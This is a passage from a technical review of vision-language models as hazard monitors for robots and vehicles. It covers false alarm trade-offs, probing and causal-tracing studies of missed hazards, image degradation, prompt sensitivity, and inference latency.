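A common defence of overreaction is that a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm, and Indukuri and colleagues take this view of the errors in their study. Choi and colleagues accept that high recall should come first in medical triage, but argue that a home monitor needs higher precision to keep its users' trust. People make such mistakes too. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to what turned out to be fireplace videos on screens. Choi and colleagues put the direct cost of such a false alarm at $1,000 to $2,500, and add that repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the system.

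For a robot, the answer depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose a share p of scenes are dangerous, the monitor has recall R, acting on a correct alarm saves a benefit B, and acting on a false one costs C. Acting on the alarms pays off on average only if the false positive rate stays below

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × R × (B / C).

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derived a more detailed version of this limit for simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. In their main tests, 11% to 14% of attempts failed. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would need a false positive rate of no more than 2.0% to 3.3%. Above that, needless restarts would make using the detector worse than never intervening.

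One real monitor caught 88% of the failures, but late. In the study's cost model, a correct alarm saved the equivalent of about 0.09 restarts, while a false alarm cost about 1.24. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms on at most 1.0% of successful attempts, but it raised them on 7.3%. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the restart with a short recovery movement, the excess cost of acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. Even so, no monitor in the main tests clearly beat never intervening.

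These limits do not apply directly to cars. Every failure in the simulation was a robot arm running out of time, so a missed failure wasted effort but hurt nobody. On a motorway, B could be a life saved, but C is also much higher because a car that stops in a fast lane for no reason can cause a collision. Dangerous scenes are also far rarer there than failed attempts were in the simulation.

An invented example shows how much the rarity of dangerous scenes matters. If a monitor had the rates GPT-4 achieved on the air-taxi scenes, a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and one motorway scene in 1,000 were dangerous, B would have to be about 112 times C for stopping the car after every alarm to be worthwhile. That ratio may be realistic for a brief slowdown on an empty road, but it is hard to believe for an emergency stop in heavy traffic. If a fast detector first filtered the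 scenes so that one in ten of those reaching the LLM was dangerous, B would only have to be about equal to C at the same two rates.

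## Why do these models report hazards that are absent and miss hazards that are visible?

Some false alarms come from object detection errors. The 2023 monitor, for example, reacted to billboards that its object detector had reported but that did not exist. But models that receive the image directly also overreact to safe scenes and miss visible dangers. Three experiments from 2026 tested possible reasons by changing one thing at a time: the position of a worker on a construction site, a single detail in an everyday scene, and the quality of the image.

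### A worker close to an excavator, or far from it

An excavator can strike anyone within reach of its boom, bucket or rotating body. A monitor on a construction site should warn when a worker is inside that area and give no warning when the worker is well outside it. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested whether two VLMs make this distinction. Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this test because dangerous and safe scenes also differ in viewpoint, surroundings and the number of people.

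Zhou therefore edited photographs of real sites. A program removed all workers from a photograph, then pasted one of them back, close to the excavator in one version and far from it in the other. The background, the machine and the worker's appearance stayed the same, so only the worker's position could explain a difference between the model's answers. After discarding flawed edits, such as those where the worker was too small to identify, Zhou had 355 pairs.

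The prompt asked whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone, or close enough to it to be at risk, and allowed only the answers "hazard" and "safe". Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 84.5% of the near images as hazards, but it also wrongly flagged 74.1% of the far ones. It classified both images correctly in only 47 pairs. InternVL3.5-8B classified all 710 images as hazards.

Distance had little effect on the false alarms. Even in the quarter of far images with the most distant workers, Qwen flagged 66%.

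Zhou also showed the models the same scenes without any worker. The table gives each model's average score, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "hazard" to the probability of "safe". A positive score means "hazard" is the more likely answer. The percentages are based on the answers the models wrote and differ slightly from the rates above.

| Version of the scene | Qwen: average score | Qwen: called hazardous | InternVL: average score | InternVL: called hazardous |
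|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.8 | 11% | 4.8 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.7 | 76% | 8.0 | 100% |
| Worker close | 1.3 | 85% | 9.1 | 100% |

Both models usually responded correctly to the worker's position, giving the near image the higher score in roughly three-quarters of the pairs. But the worker's presence affected the scores far more. Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker next to the machine, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. For Qwen, the presence of a worker was enough to change most verdicts from "safe" to "hazard".

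Zhou attributes the false alarms to a learned association between danger and workers appearing with excavators. That explanation fits Qwen better than InternVL, because an excavator and a question about being struck were enough for InternVL to report a hazard to "the visible worker" even when there was no worker.

Text can also trigger such associations. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a safety judge for robots on pairs of safe and unsafe scenes. The judge caught most unsafe cases from the text alone. Adding the image cut its false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.15 with a small Qwen model and from 0.25 to 0.14 with a larger one. The image therefore helped mainly by ruling out dangers that the text had suggested.

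### What the models registered but did not use

Zhou considered three explanations for the false alarms. The models might not recognise the worker or the machine, might not detect the distance between them, or might detect it but give it too little weight. The models' answers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Zhou also examined the numbers the models compute internally.

The method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers. If a probe can predict whether a worker is near or far in new scenes, the model's internal state must contain information about the worker's position. Zhou measured how often a randomly chosen near image scored higher than a randomly chosen far one, where guessing would give 0.5.

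| Source of the score | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| A probe of its internal state | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Both models thus had more information about the position than their answers showed. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, probes correctly indicated a worker, an excavator and a safe distance. Zhou concludes that better object recognition or spatial perception alone is unlikely to solve the problem, and that the model's verdict should depend more on the spatial information it already has.

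This conclusion is less certain for real photographs. On 140 unedited images, all showing both a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes and 89% of the safe ones. The probe trained on the edited pairs scored 0.52 on these images, close to chance. The probe may have been too specialised, since each edited image contained one clearly visible worker. But Qwen may also encode distances less accurately in crowded scenes, in which case better spatial perception would still help.

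Recognition also failed on some of the edited pairs. When asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen answered yes for only 55% of the far images, but it called 76% of them hazardous. In at least a fifth of the far images, it therefore reported a danger to a worker but answered, when asked, that no worker was visible.

Zhou tried several ways to correct the verdicts. Switching off individual parts of the network did not selectively remove the false alarms. Zhou had more success with a method that pushed Qwen's internal state towards "safe" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. At a recall of 78%, this method produced a false positive rate of 42%, compared with 64% for changing the alarm threshold.

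The overall gain was small, however. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.675, compared with 0.648 for the best possible threshold. The method changed none of InternVL's answers, and it relies on the probe that failed on real photographs. Zhou also recommends adding a separate module to measure distances, or fine-tuning on paired safe and unsafe scenes that show workers and machines together, but did not test either.

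### A hazard recognised but judged safe

On the construction site, false alarms were the main problem. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), the models missed hazards more often than they raised false alarms in scenes where the danger depended on one detail.

The researchers built 60 pairs of images that differed only within a small edited region, typically less than 3% of the picture. Each pair came with a request that was harmless by itself but became unsafe with one of the two images. For example, "Can I cross the light now?" was safe with the image of a green light and unsafe with the image of a red one. In another pair, the driver of a twelve-foot truck asked whether it would fit under an overpass, and the edited sign gave a clearance of ten feet.

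For each pair, the models judged whether each combination of image and request was safe. They also answered a perception question about the edited detail, such as whether the light was red. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images.

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with correct perception answers, of 60 | 51 | 48 | 48 |
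| Pairs with correct safety verdicts, of 60 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard correctly perceived | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

The models missed 78 unsafe images in total, but in 61 of those cases they answered the perception question correctly. A tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain this, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also correctly answered "no" for the safe image. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Gemma-4-26B had perceived the hazard in 25 of the 32 unsafe images it missed, and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24.

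Unlike the safety question, the perception question points the model to the relevant detail. A model that answers the perception question correctly can therefore recognise the hazard when prompted, but may not have noticed it while judging the scene.

Al Maruf and colleagues describe a similar error in a road scene, where MiniCPM-V-4.6 correctly identified a bus or truck blocking the view but misjudged when the danger would arise and how serious it was. Other errors begin with perception or attention. In another of their images, the models focused on a conspicuous rickshaw and underestimated the risk to a pedestrian.

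### Tracing a verdict through the model

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used causal tracing to find where information about the hazards was lost. A VLM processes image patches and pieces of text together through a series of layers. At each layer, every patch and piece of text has a list of numbers called its state, and a mechanism called attention moves information from one state to another. The model bases its answer on the state of the final piece of text.

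A probe shows that a state contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Causal tracing tests this by intervening:

1. Run the model on the safe image and save all the states.
2. Run it on the unsafe image, but at one layer replace some of the states with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how far the verdict moves towards "safe".

The measure is the recovery,

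R = (P_replaced − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe),

where P_safe and P_unsafe are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict in the two normal runs, and P_replaced is the probability after the replacement. Suppose the model gives the green light a probability of 0.9 and the red light 0.1. If replacing the states of the traffic-light patches raises the second figure to 0.5, the recovery is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. Those patches then account for half of the difference between the verdicts at that layer.

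The team first traced pairs that the models had judged correctly and found three stages:

| States replaced | Where they mattered | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the edited region | Early layers | 0.34–0.57 on average |
| The same number of random patches | Same layers, for comparison | At most 0.02 |
| Text after the image | Middle layers | 0.59–0.94 at its peak |
| Final piece of text | From layer 44 of 64, 18 of 28 or 26 of 48, depending on the model | 0.91–0.96 |

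Information about the red light therefore passes from the image patches to the text of the request, and then to the final piece. A separate test supported this route. When the researchers stopped the final piece from drawing on the image directly, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained, but only 24% to 56% remained when they stopped the text after the image from doing so.

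They then examined the hazards that the models had perceived but judged safe. The states of the edited image patches changed about as much as they did in correctly judged pairs, but the states of the text changed only 9% to 20% as much. When the models answered the perception question instead, the text states changed 75% to 85% as much. The image patches contained the information, but little of it reached the text when the models were judging safety.

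This may also explain why Zhou's probes did better than the models' answers. The probes averaged the states of all pieces, including the image patches, so they could use spatial information that never reached the text.

### Strengthening the weak link

Reading the model's final state differently would help little, because most of the information about these hazards is lost before that point. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final state, and it ranked safe and unsafe images about as well as the model's own answer did.

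One remedy estimates which image patches would push the text most strongly towards "unsafe", then multiplies the text's attention to the top 10% of those patches by 32 before the model normalises the attention weights. This recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards it targeted, while changing the alarm threshold recovered 18.

The remedy also caused 15 new false alarms among the 142 safe images that the models had classified correctly, compared with 12 for the new threshold. A monitor used mostly on safe scenes could therefore produce many new false alarms along with the additional detections.

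On MSSBench, a separate collection of 600 pairs, the same settings raised the share of unsafe images flagged from 24% to 39% across the three models, and the share of safe images flagged from 4% to 7%. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the images used to develop it, but the models still missed most of the unsafe situations.

The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so only the developer could apply it to a closed commercial model. The scenes were mostly everyday situations in single images, and no one has shown that the method works on video from a moving vehicle.

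### When the image is damaged

Motion, darkness, weather and dirt can also degrade images from a vehicle's camera. Richards tested how such conditions affect the CLIP hazard score, which compares an image with phrases for dangerous and safe scenes. Richards applied seven kinds of degradation, each at five strengths, to 2,000 road photographs and recorded how often the result changed between dangerous and safe.

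| Damage | Verdicts that flipped | Towards "safe" | Towards "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion (part of the image covered) | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. A monitor with a motion-blurred camera would tend to stop raising alarms, while one with a partly covered lens would tend to raise extra ones. An average over all seven kinds of damage would hide this difference.

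Richards compared each verdict with CLIP's own verdict on the undamaged photograph, so a flip is not necessarily an error. If CLIP had wrongly called an empty road hazardous, a flip to "safe" would correct the mistake. The last two columns, which the paper calls false negative and false positive rates, are shares of all images and do not measure accuracy. The rates also depend on the levels of damage chosen, which for occlusion ranged from 5% to 60% of the image.

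A monitor could not reliably detect unstable verdicts by measuring how far the embedding had moved. For JPEG compression, larger movements usually accompanied larger changes in the hazard score (a rank correlation of 0.71). For occlusion, the correlation was only 0.27, and the score could change a lot even when the embedding moved little. Richards recommends reporting verdict flips separately for each kind of damage, which would reveal these weaknesses but not fix them.

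The camera's position can also matter. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments of their simulated races from four viewpoints, and their CLIP score showed a clear drop before collisions only in the driver's view. In two other simulated environments, different viewpoints produced the signal.

### Damage measured against correct answers

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with at most about 10 billion parameters under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. Glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about objects and their positions. It hardly changed the model's accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests (55.8% and 56.4%), perhaps because the model could answer many of them from general driving knowledge.

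Glare lowered Qwen's accuracy but not its confidence. The published figures suggest that its confidence averaged over 90% on the object questions both with and without glare. A monitor that relied on this confidence would not detect the drop in accuracy.

Mammen and colleagues also tried an existing method that uses the model's attention to emphasise relevant parts of the image. It raised Qwen's accuracy under glare by 5.4 percentage points on the object questions but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 2.4.

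Damaged images can make models invent objects and overlook real ones. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, found both errors when they blurred, darkened or partly covered street images with known contents. The strongest darkening cut the standard score for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, from 77 to 26, so their description of the damage as moderate by that measure does not fit all their settings.

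### What happens when dirt covers the hazard

Richards's partly covered images mostly produced extra alarms, but the effect can differ when the covered part contains the hazard. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested models that plan a vehicle's path from camera images. They placed the same simulated dirt or glare either over a road user in the vehicle's path or elsewhere in the image, then checked the plans against the road users' recorded movements.

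When the planner AutoVLA was given undamaged images, 16.1% of its plans led to a collision. The rate rose to 20.9% when dirt covered the hazard, but only to 16.9% when the same amount of dirt was elsewhere in the image. In 92% of the scenes where covering the hazard caused a new collision, AutoVLA planned to travel farther than it had with the clear image. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, instead slowed down when something hid the hazard, and its collision rate in daylight hardly changed.

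Guo and Song's remedy replaces damaged areas with the same areas from the last clear image, or replaces the whole image if the damage is extensive. On scenes not used to develop the method, this lowered AutoVLA's collision rate with a covered hazard from 25.6% to 21.5%, close to the 19.8% it had with clear images. They tested planners, not monitors that give a verdict, but a monitor could repair its images in the same way. The repair cannot reveal a hazard that appeared after the lens became dirty, because the last clear image does not show it.

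## How much does the verdict depend on how the question is put?

The wording of a prompt can change a verdict even when the scene stays the same. When Elhafsi and colleagues reordered the listed objects, the 2023 monitor reversed its verdicts on both the harmless building by the road and the missed stop sign.

A designer cannot solve this problem just by choosing one prompt, because the list of objects is new for every frame. Sorting the list alphabetically would make the monitor's answers more repeatable, but its verdict on a billboard could still depend on which objects came before the billboard in the list.

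The worked example also affected the answers. The LLM often copied the example's reasoning, but without examples its answers became more inventive, less reliable and less relevant to driving. Elhafsi and colleagues kept the example for the car. Their second monitor was for a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. They gave it no examples because the arm encountered a wide variety of household objects and the LLM relied too heavily on the examples it was given.

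### The prompt also describes the robot

Some changes of wording should change the verdict, because the prompt also describes what the particular robot handles badly. The robot arm's prompt includes a warning that the arm may mistake an object for a block or bowl if they look alike. Without that warning, an LLM would have little reason to flag a chocolate bar in a yellow wrapper near yellow blocks. The prompt also contains an instruction to flag any similarity "just in case", which sets how cautious the monitor should be.

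The car's prompt describes the car's weaknesses mainly through the example of the green balloon. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest replacing such hand-written descriptions by fine-tuning the LLM on the robot's own data, or by giving it the robot's state and actions as well as its observations.

New information about what the robot can handle should change some verdicts, but reordering the list or replacing a word with a synonym should not.

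### SAVANT's four layers

SAVANT, a framework first released in 2025 and later revised, gives the model a fixed procedure. A VLM describes a road scene in four layers, with a separate query for each:

- **street:** layout, lanes, surface and markings
- **infrastructure:** traffic lights, signs, cones, barriers and roadworks
- **movable objects:** vehicles, pedestrians and anything else that can move
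- **environment:** weather, visibility and lighting

A fifth query gives the model the image again, together with the four descriptions. The model analyses each layer, decides whether it is anomalous and then judges the whole scene. Because it still has the image, it can use details that the descriptions left out.

The team first tested 33 VLMs with a plain prompt on about 1,000 real road images, half of them anomalous. Accuracy ranged from 44% for Gemma 3 12B to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many models missed a large share of the anomalies. Recall was 77% for GPT-5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

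The next table shows how Gemini 2.0 Flash did with different prompts. The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| Task given to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the image (plain prompt) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Describe the scene freely, then judge image and description | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Judge the image layer by layer in a single query | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
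| Full SAVANT procedure | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Full SAVANT procedure with optimised prompts | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The single layered query had the highest recall but more than doubled the false positive rate. The full procedure with optimised prompts was a clearer improvement because it caught far more anomalies than the plain prompt and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2026), SAVANT's project page, reports an overall recall gain of about 18.5 percentage points over plain prompting. For the five models with detailed results, the optimised procedure raised recall by 16 to 28 points over the plain image prompt. Some of these gains came with many more false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's recall rose from 0.53 to 0.75, but its false positive rate rose from about 0.29 to 0.44, so accuracy improved only from 62% to 66%.

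The layers may not account for all of SAVANT's improvement, because its prompts also contain hints. The infrastructure prompt mentions signs on billboards, traffic lights carried by vehicles and the moon mistaken for a traffic light, which gives the model an advantage on such scenes. However, the plain prompt also guided the model, by casting it as a fault monitor and including four questions much like those in the 2023 prompt.

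The team also used SAVANT with its best commercial model to label 9,640 road images, and people corrected some of the labels. Training on these data raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 55% to 93.8% and its recall from 48% to 90.8%. The trained model's published precision implies a false positive rate of about 3%.

These figures measure the effect of training on thousands of labelled scenes, so they are not comparable with the 18.5-point gain from prompting. In the same work, Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 89.6% recall and 88.0% accuracy with optimised prompts and no fine-tuning.

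The best fine-tuned model answered in one word. A version trained to write out the four layers before answering reached only 83.7% accuracy, perhaps because it had more to learn in the same amount of training. NVIDIA's fine-tuned Cosmos-Reason1 also did better when it answered directly. Written reasoning can help an untuned model but may not be necessary after fine-tuning.

### Why one prompt scored zero

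Runwal and colleagues tested prompts of different lengths on Cosmos-Reason1-7B in 2026. Of their 2,162 images, 1,715 showed road damage such as cracks and potholes, and 447 showed clean city roads, so the test did not cover misleading combinations of familiar objects.

The team compared a long prompt with a pruned one and a minimal one. The long prompt listed types of damage, gave thresholds for severity and required the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked fields. The team used two compressed versions of the model, one storing each weight in 8 bits and the other in 4.

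| Version | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Long | 84.1% | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| 8-bit | Pruned | 53.9% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| 8-bit | Minimal | – | – | 0% |
| 4-bit | Long | 82.8% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| 4-bit | Pruned | 98.0% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| 4-bit | Minimal | – | – | 0% |
| No model | Always "anomaly" | 79.3% | 100% | 88.5% |

The program that read the model's answers expected the marked fields and could not read any answer given to the minimal prompt, so the zeros do not show that the model failed to recognise the damage. In a separate video test, the same model gave readable one-word verdicts, so it did not need the fields to answer.

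The 60% F1 score is also weak, because calling every image anomalous would score 88.5%, as shown in the last row, which is not in the paper. That strategy would have a precision of 79.3%, only slightly below the model's 82.8%. The model flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the clean ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With the pruned prompt, the 4-bit version raised hardly any alarms, while the 8-bit version flagged 41% of the clean roads and only 12.5% of the damaged ones. If some of these answers were also unreadable, the scores combine formatting failures with misclassifications.

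Runwal and colleagues' experiment supports only the conclusion that the long prompt worked best with this model and the program used to read its answers. They conclude more broadly that long structured prompts are essential, although elsewhere in the paper they praise minimal prompts for preserving robustness.

### Format, definition and reasoning

The long prompt differed from the minimal one in its output format, definition of an anomaly and instructions for reasoning. The effects of such differences have different causes and remedies, though researchers often call them all "prompt sensitivity".

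**Output format** determines whether a program can read the verdict. Designers can often fix a format failure without changing the model, for example by allowing only two answers. A study also has to decide how to count unreadable answers. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open VLMs on driving questions and left unclear answers out of its accuracy figures. This can make a model that often answers unclearly look better than it is. A monitor on the road has to treat an unclear answer as either an alarm or no alarm.

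**The definition** determines which scenes should raise an alarm. Choi and colleagues asked four models to report only clear and immediate risks, which reduced overreaction but made the models miss more emergencies. Leaving the definition out can increase overreaction. When Zhou removed the task description from the construction-site prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to answer "hazard" whatever the image showed, and the gap between its average scores for near and distant workers shrank from 0.54 to 0.07.

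A list of specific questions also defines for a model what counts as a hazard. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) compared a model's answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire with the same model's free description, which a second model sorted into hazard categories.

| Result | Questionnaire | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 63.1% | 53.6% |
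| False alarm rate | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Recall for roadside activity | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Recall for a closing gap | 55.6% | 0% |

The questionnaire raised recall and lowered the false alarm rate, so a lower threshold for raising alarms cannot explain the result. The free description often omitted hazards that the model could report when asked. But the questionnaire changed both the definition and the output format, and the second model may have made sorting errors, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

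**The reasoning steps** affect the model's verdict. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 recognised far more of the dangers when it first assessed each object in writing, and it raised only slightly more false alarms.

It also matters whether the reasoning comes before or after the verdict. A model generates its answer in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot influence it. SAVANT's published plain prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, while its layered prompt asks for an analysis of each layer before the verdict on that layer. This may account for part of the difference in their results, although SAVANT also used a software module that normally adds a reasoning step before the answer.

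### The same question in different words

Small changes in wording can matter even when the format, definition and reasoning steps stay the same. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small VLMs on simple traffic questions, with each question asked in its original form and in three reworded versions.

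Changing a question about CARLA images from "Are there any pedestrians crossing the road?" to "Do you see any pedestrians ..." lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's accuracy from 53.8% to 20.6%. The same change raised Ovis2-1B's accuracy by 21.0 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the word "currently" made most models more likely to answer "no".

Rewording the questions changed the small models' accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points on average. The accuracy of the much larger InternVL3-78B changed by only 1.3 points on average, but by 8.4 points on the question about pedestrians crossing the road.

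False alarms can change just as much. On 200 real photographs labelled as having no pedestrians, InternVL2.5-2B-MPO reported a pedestrian in 4.5% of cases with the original question and 47.5% with a version beginning "Do you see". The labels may have missed some distant pedestrians, but that cannot explain the increase because the photographs were the same for both questions.

A model can be consistent without being correct, for example by always answering "yes". Gangisetty and colleagues therefore tested each question in two paraphrased versions and one negated version. A typical question was whether the driver should turn on the headlights.

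On questions about bad weather, the models answered paraphrases consistently in 78.5% to 87.1% of cases. But five of the six models answered only 36.6% to 52.2% of the negated questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 73.4%. On questions about junctions, including where other road users were and what they would do, the models answered paraphrases consistently in only 55% to 61% of cases.

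Some models were also biased towards one answer. On the weather questions, Moondream 2B was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM 2.2B had the opposite bias, scoring 43.8% when the answer was "yes" and 85.8% when it was "no". A monitor using a model biased towards "yes" could raise too many alarms if the question was "Is this scene dangerous?" and too few if it was "Is this scene safe?"

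### Reporting a range instead of one number

A better test would first vary the three kinds of prompt effect separately. With two output formats, two definitions and two sets of reasoning steps, there are eight combinations. The average effect of the format on recall is then

E = ¼ × Σ [R(f₁, d, r) − R(f₂, d, r)],

where R is the recall with a given prompt, f₁ and f₂ are the formats, and the sum covers the four combinations of definition d and reasoning steps r. The same calculation works for the other two effects, and for the false positive rate. If the two definitions disagree about which scenes are anomalous, each needs its own set of correct answers.

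For each combination, researchers should then try several prompts with the same meaning. They could change synonyms, shuffle any list of objects and ask the opposite question. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.19 |

Recall ranges from 0.70 to 0.92 across the prompts, and reporting only prompt A would give 0.92. From A to C, recall and the false positive rate fall together, as they would if the model had merely become less willing to raise an alarm. Prompt D has lower recall and a higher false positive rate than B and C, so it probably made the model worse at telling anomalies from normal scenes. Researchers should also report the share of scenes whose verdict changes between prompts, because gains on some scenes can cancel losses on others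 and leave the average unchanged.

Accuracy may also vary when the same prompt is run again. According to the list of optimised prompts on SAVANT's project page, the optimisation program left the instructions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B unchanged and added no examples, but the published accuracy of the full procedure rose from 45% to 59%. The list may contain an error, or something else in the set-up may have changed. If the set-up was identical, the 14-point difference arose by chance, and smaller differences between prompts would be weak evidence that one works better than another for this model.

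A robot will normally use only one prompt, so its designers may care most about the best one. They should choose it on one set of scenes and test it on another, since the best of many prompts on a single set may score well partly by luck. They would also need to repeat the test after changing the model, because the same rewording improved Ovis2-1B's results but severely harmed DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's.

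## How long does an answer take, and what is lost by making it faster?

In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 recognised more dangers when it wrote out its reasoning. But writing takes time, and a vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. Engineers have found several ways to shorten the wait. Some cause little or no loss of accuracy, but one made a monitor miss nearly nine out of ten hazards.

### One token at a time

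Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass because all the tokens are already there. To write an answer, it needs a further pass for every new token, since each one depends on those before it. The delay is therefore roughly

T = T_image + T_read + n × t + T_network,

where T_image is the time to encode the images, T_read the time to read the input, n the number of tokens in the answer and t the time per token. T_network is the time to send data to a remote server and back, and is zero if the model runs on board.

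The chip company NVIDIA published a breakdown of these times in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The paper describes a driving model that writes a short explanation and then plans the car's path. On a workstation graphics card, the steps took:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the camera images | 3.4 ms |
| Reading the images and text | 16.5 ms |
| Writing 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 ms |
| Planning the path | 8.8 ms |
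| **Total** | 99 ms |

Writing took about 70% of the time, or 1.75 ms per token. At that speed, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds.

Images lengthen the reading step because the model turns each one into many tokens, 160 in NVIDIA's basic design. Four cameras with four frames each would produce 2,560 tokens. NVIDIA also tested an encoder that used only 8 tokens per image, and the planned paths were just as accurate on average. However, if the encoder lost a small object that matters in only a few scenes, an average over ordinary driving might not show it.

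An embedding model stops after the reading step, so the term n × t disappears. This is why AESOP, the two-stage monitor from 2024, uses embeddings for its fast detector.

### From seconds to metres

Sinha and colleagues timed AESOP's components on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. The GPT models ran on remote servers. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second).

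| Component (2024) | Average time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT object detector | 0.025 s | 0.3 m |
| MPNet embedding (110 million parameters) | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Mistral embedding (7 billion parameters) | 0.32 s | 4 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written reasoning | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 18.88 s | 262 m |

The detector and MPNet together took 0.053 seconds, about 1/350 of GPT-4's time. Comparing the new embedding with the stored ones added almost no time. Mistral's embedding also needs only one pass, but through a much larger model.

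These timings are out of date, and newer models and chips can be much faster, but the distances for a given delay still apply. If a monitor takes half a second to answer, the car travels about 7 metres before it can react.

The average is also too optimistic for planning a safe manoeuvre, because some answers take longer. Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 95% of the answers arrived within 4.3 seconds, which corresponds to 60 metres of travel. They used 4.3 seconds as the limit when planning the drone's fallbacks.

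The delay can also include the time until the next check starts. If a monitor starts a check every half second and needs half a second to answer, up to a full second can pass between the hazard's appearance and the alarm. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

### How a VLM became fifty times faster

Runwal and colleagues, who also ran the road-damage test, tried to make a VLM fast enough to watch live video. Their "semantic observer" is meant to run once or twice a second alongside the driving system and hand control to a backup system when it raises an alarm. The unoptimised Cosmos-Reason1-7B needed about 25 seconds per frame on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. The optimised version needed about 0.5 seconds.

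One of the changes was FlashAttention2, a faster way to calculate attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The standard method writes the whole table of comparisons to the card's main memory and reads it back, which is slow. FlashAttention2 works through the table in small blocks, using fast memory on the chip. The results differ only by tiny rounding errors, so this speed-up should not affect the monitor's accuracy.

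The team also limited the answer to three tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and reduced the precision of the model's weights. Most of the speed-up must have come from changes other than the reduced precision, because the 16-bit version, with its weights at full precision, already took only 0.485 seconds. The paper's abstract, however, attributes much of the speed-up to the reduced precision.

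### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation stores a model's weights, or parameters, with fewer bits, which means rounding them to a smaller set of values. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, 8 bits 256 and 4 bits only 16. A simple version divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result:

q = round(w / s), and later w ≈ s × q.

With s = 0.1, four invented weights would change as follows:

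| Original weight | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored number** | 1 | −4 | 7 | 0 |
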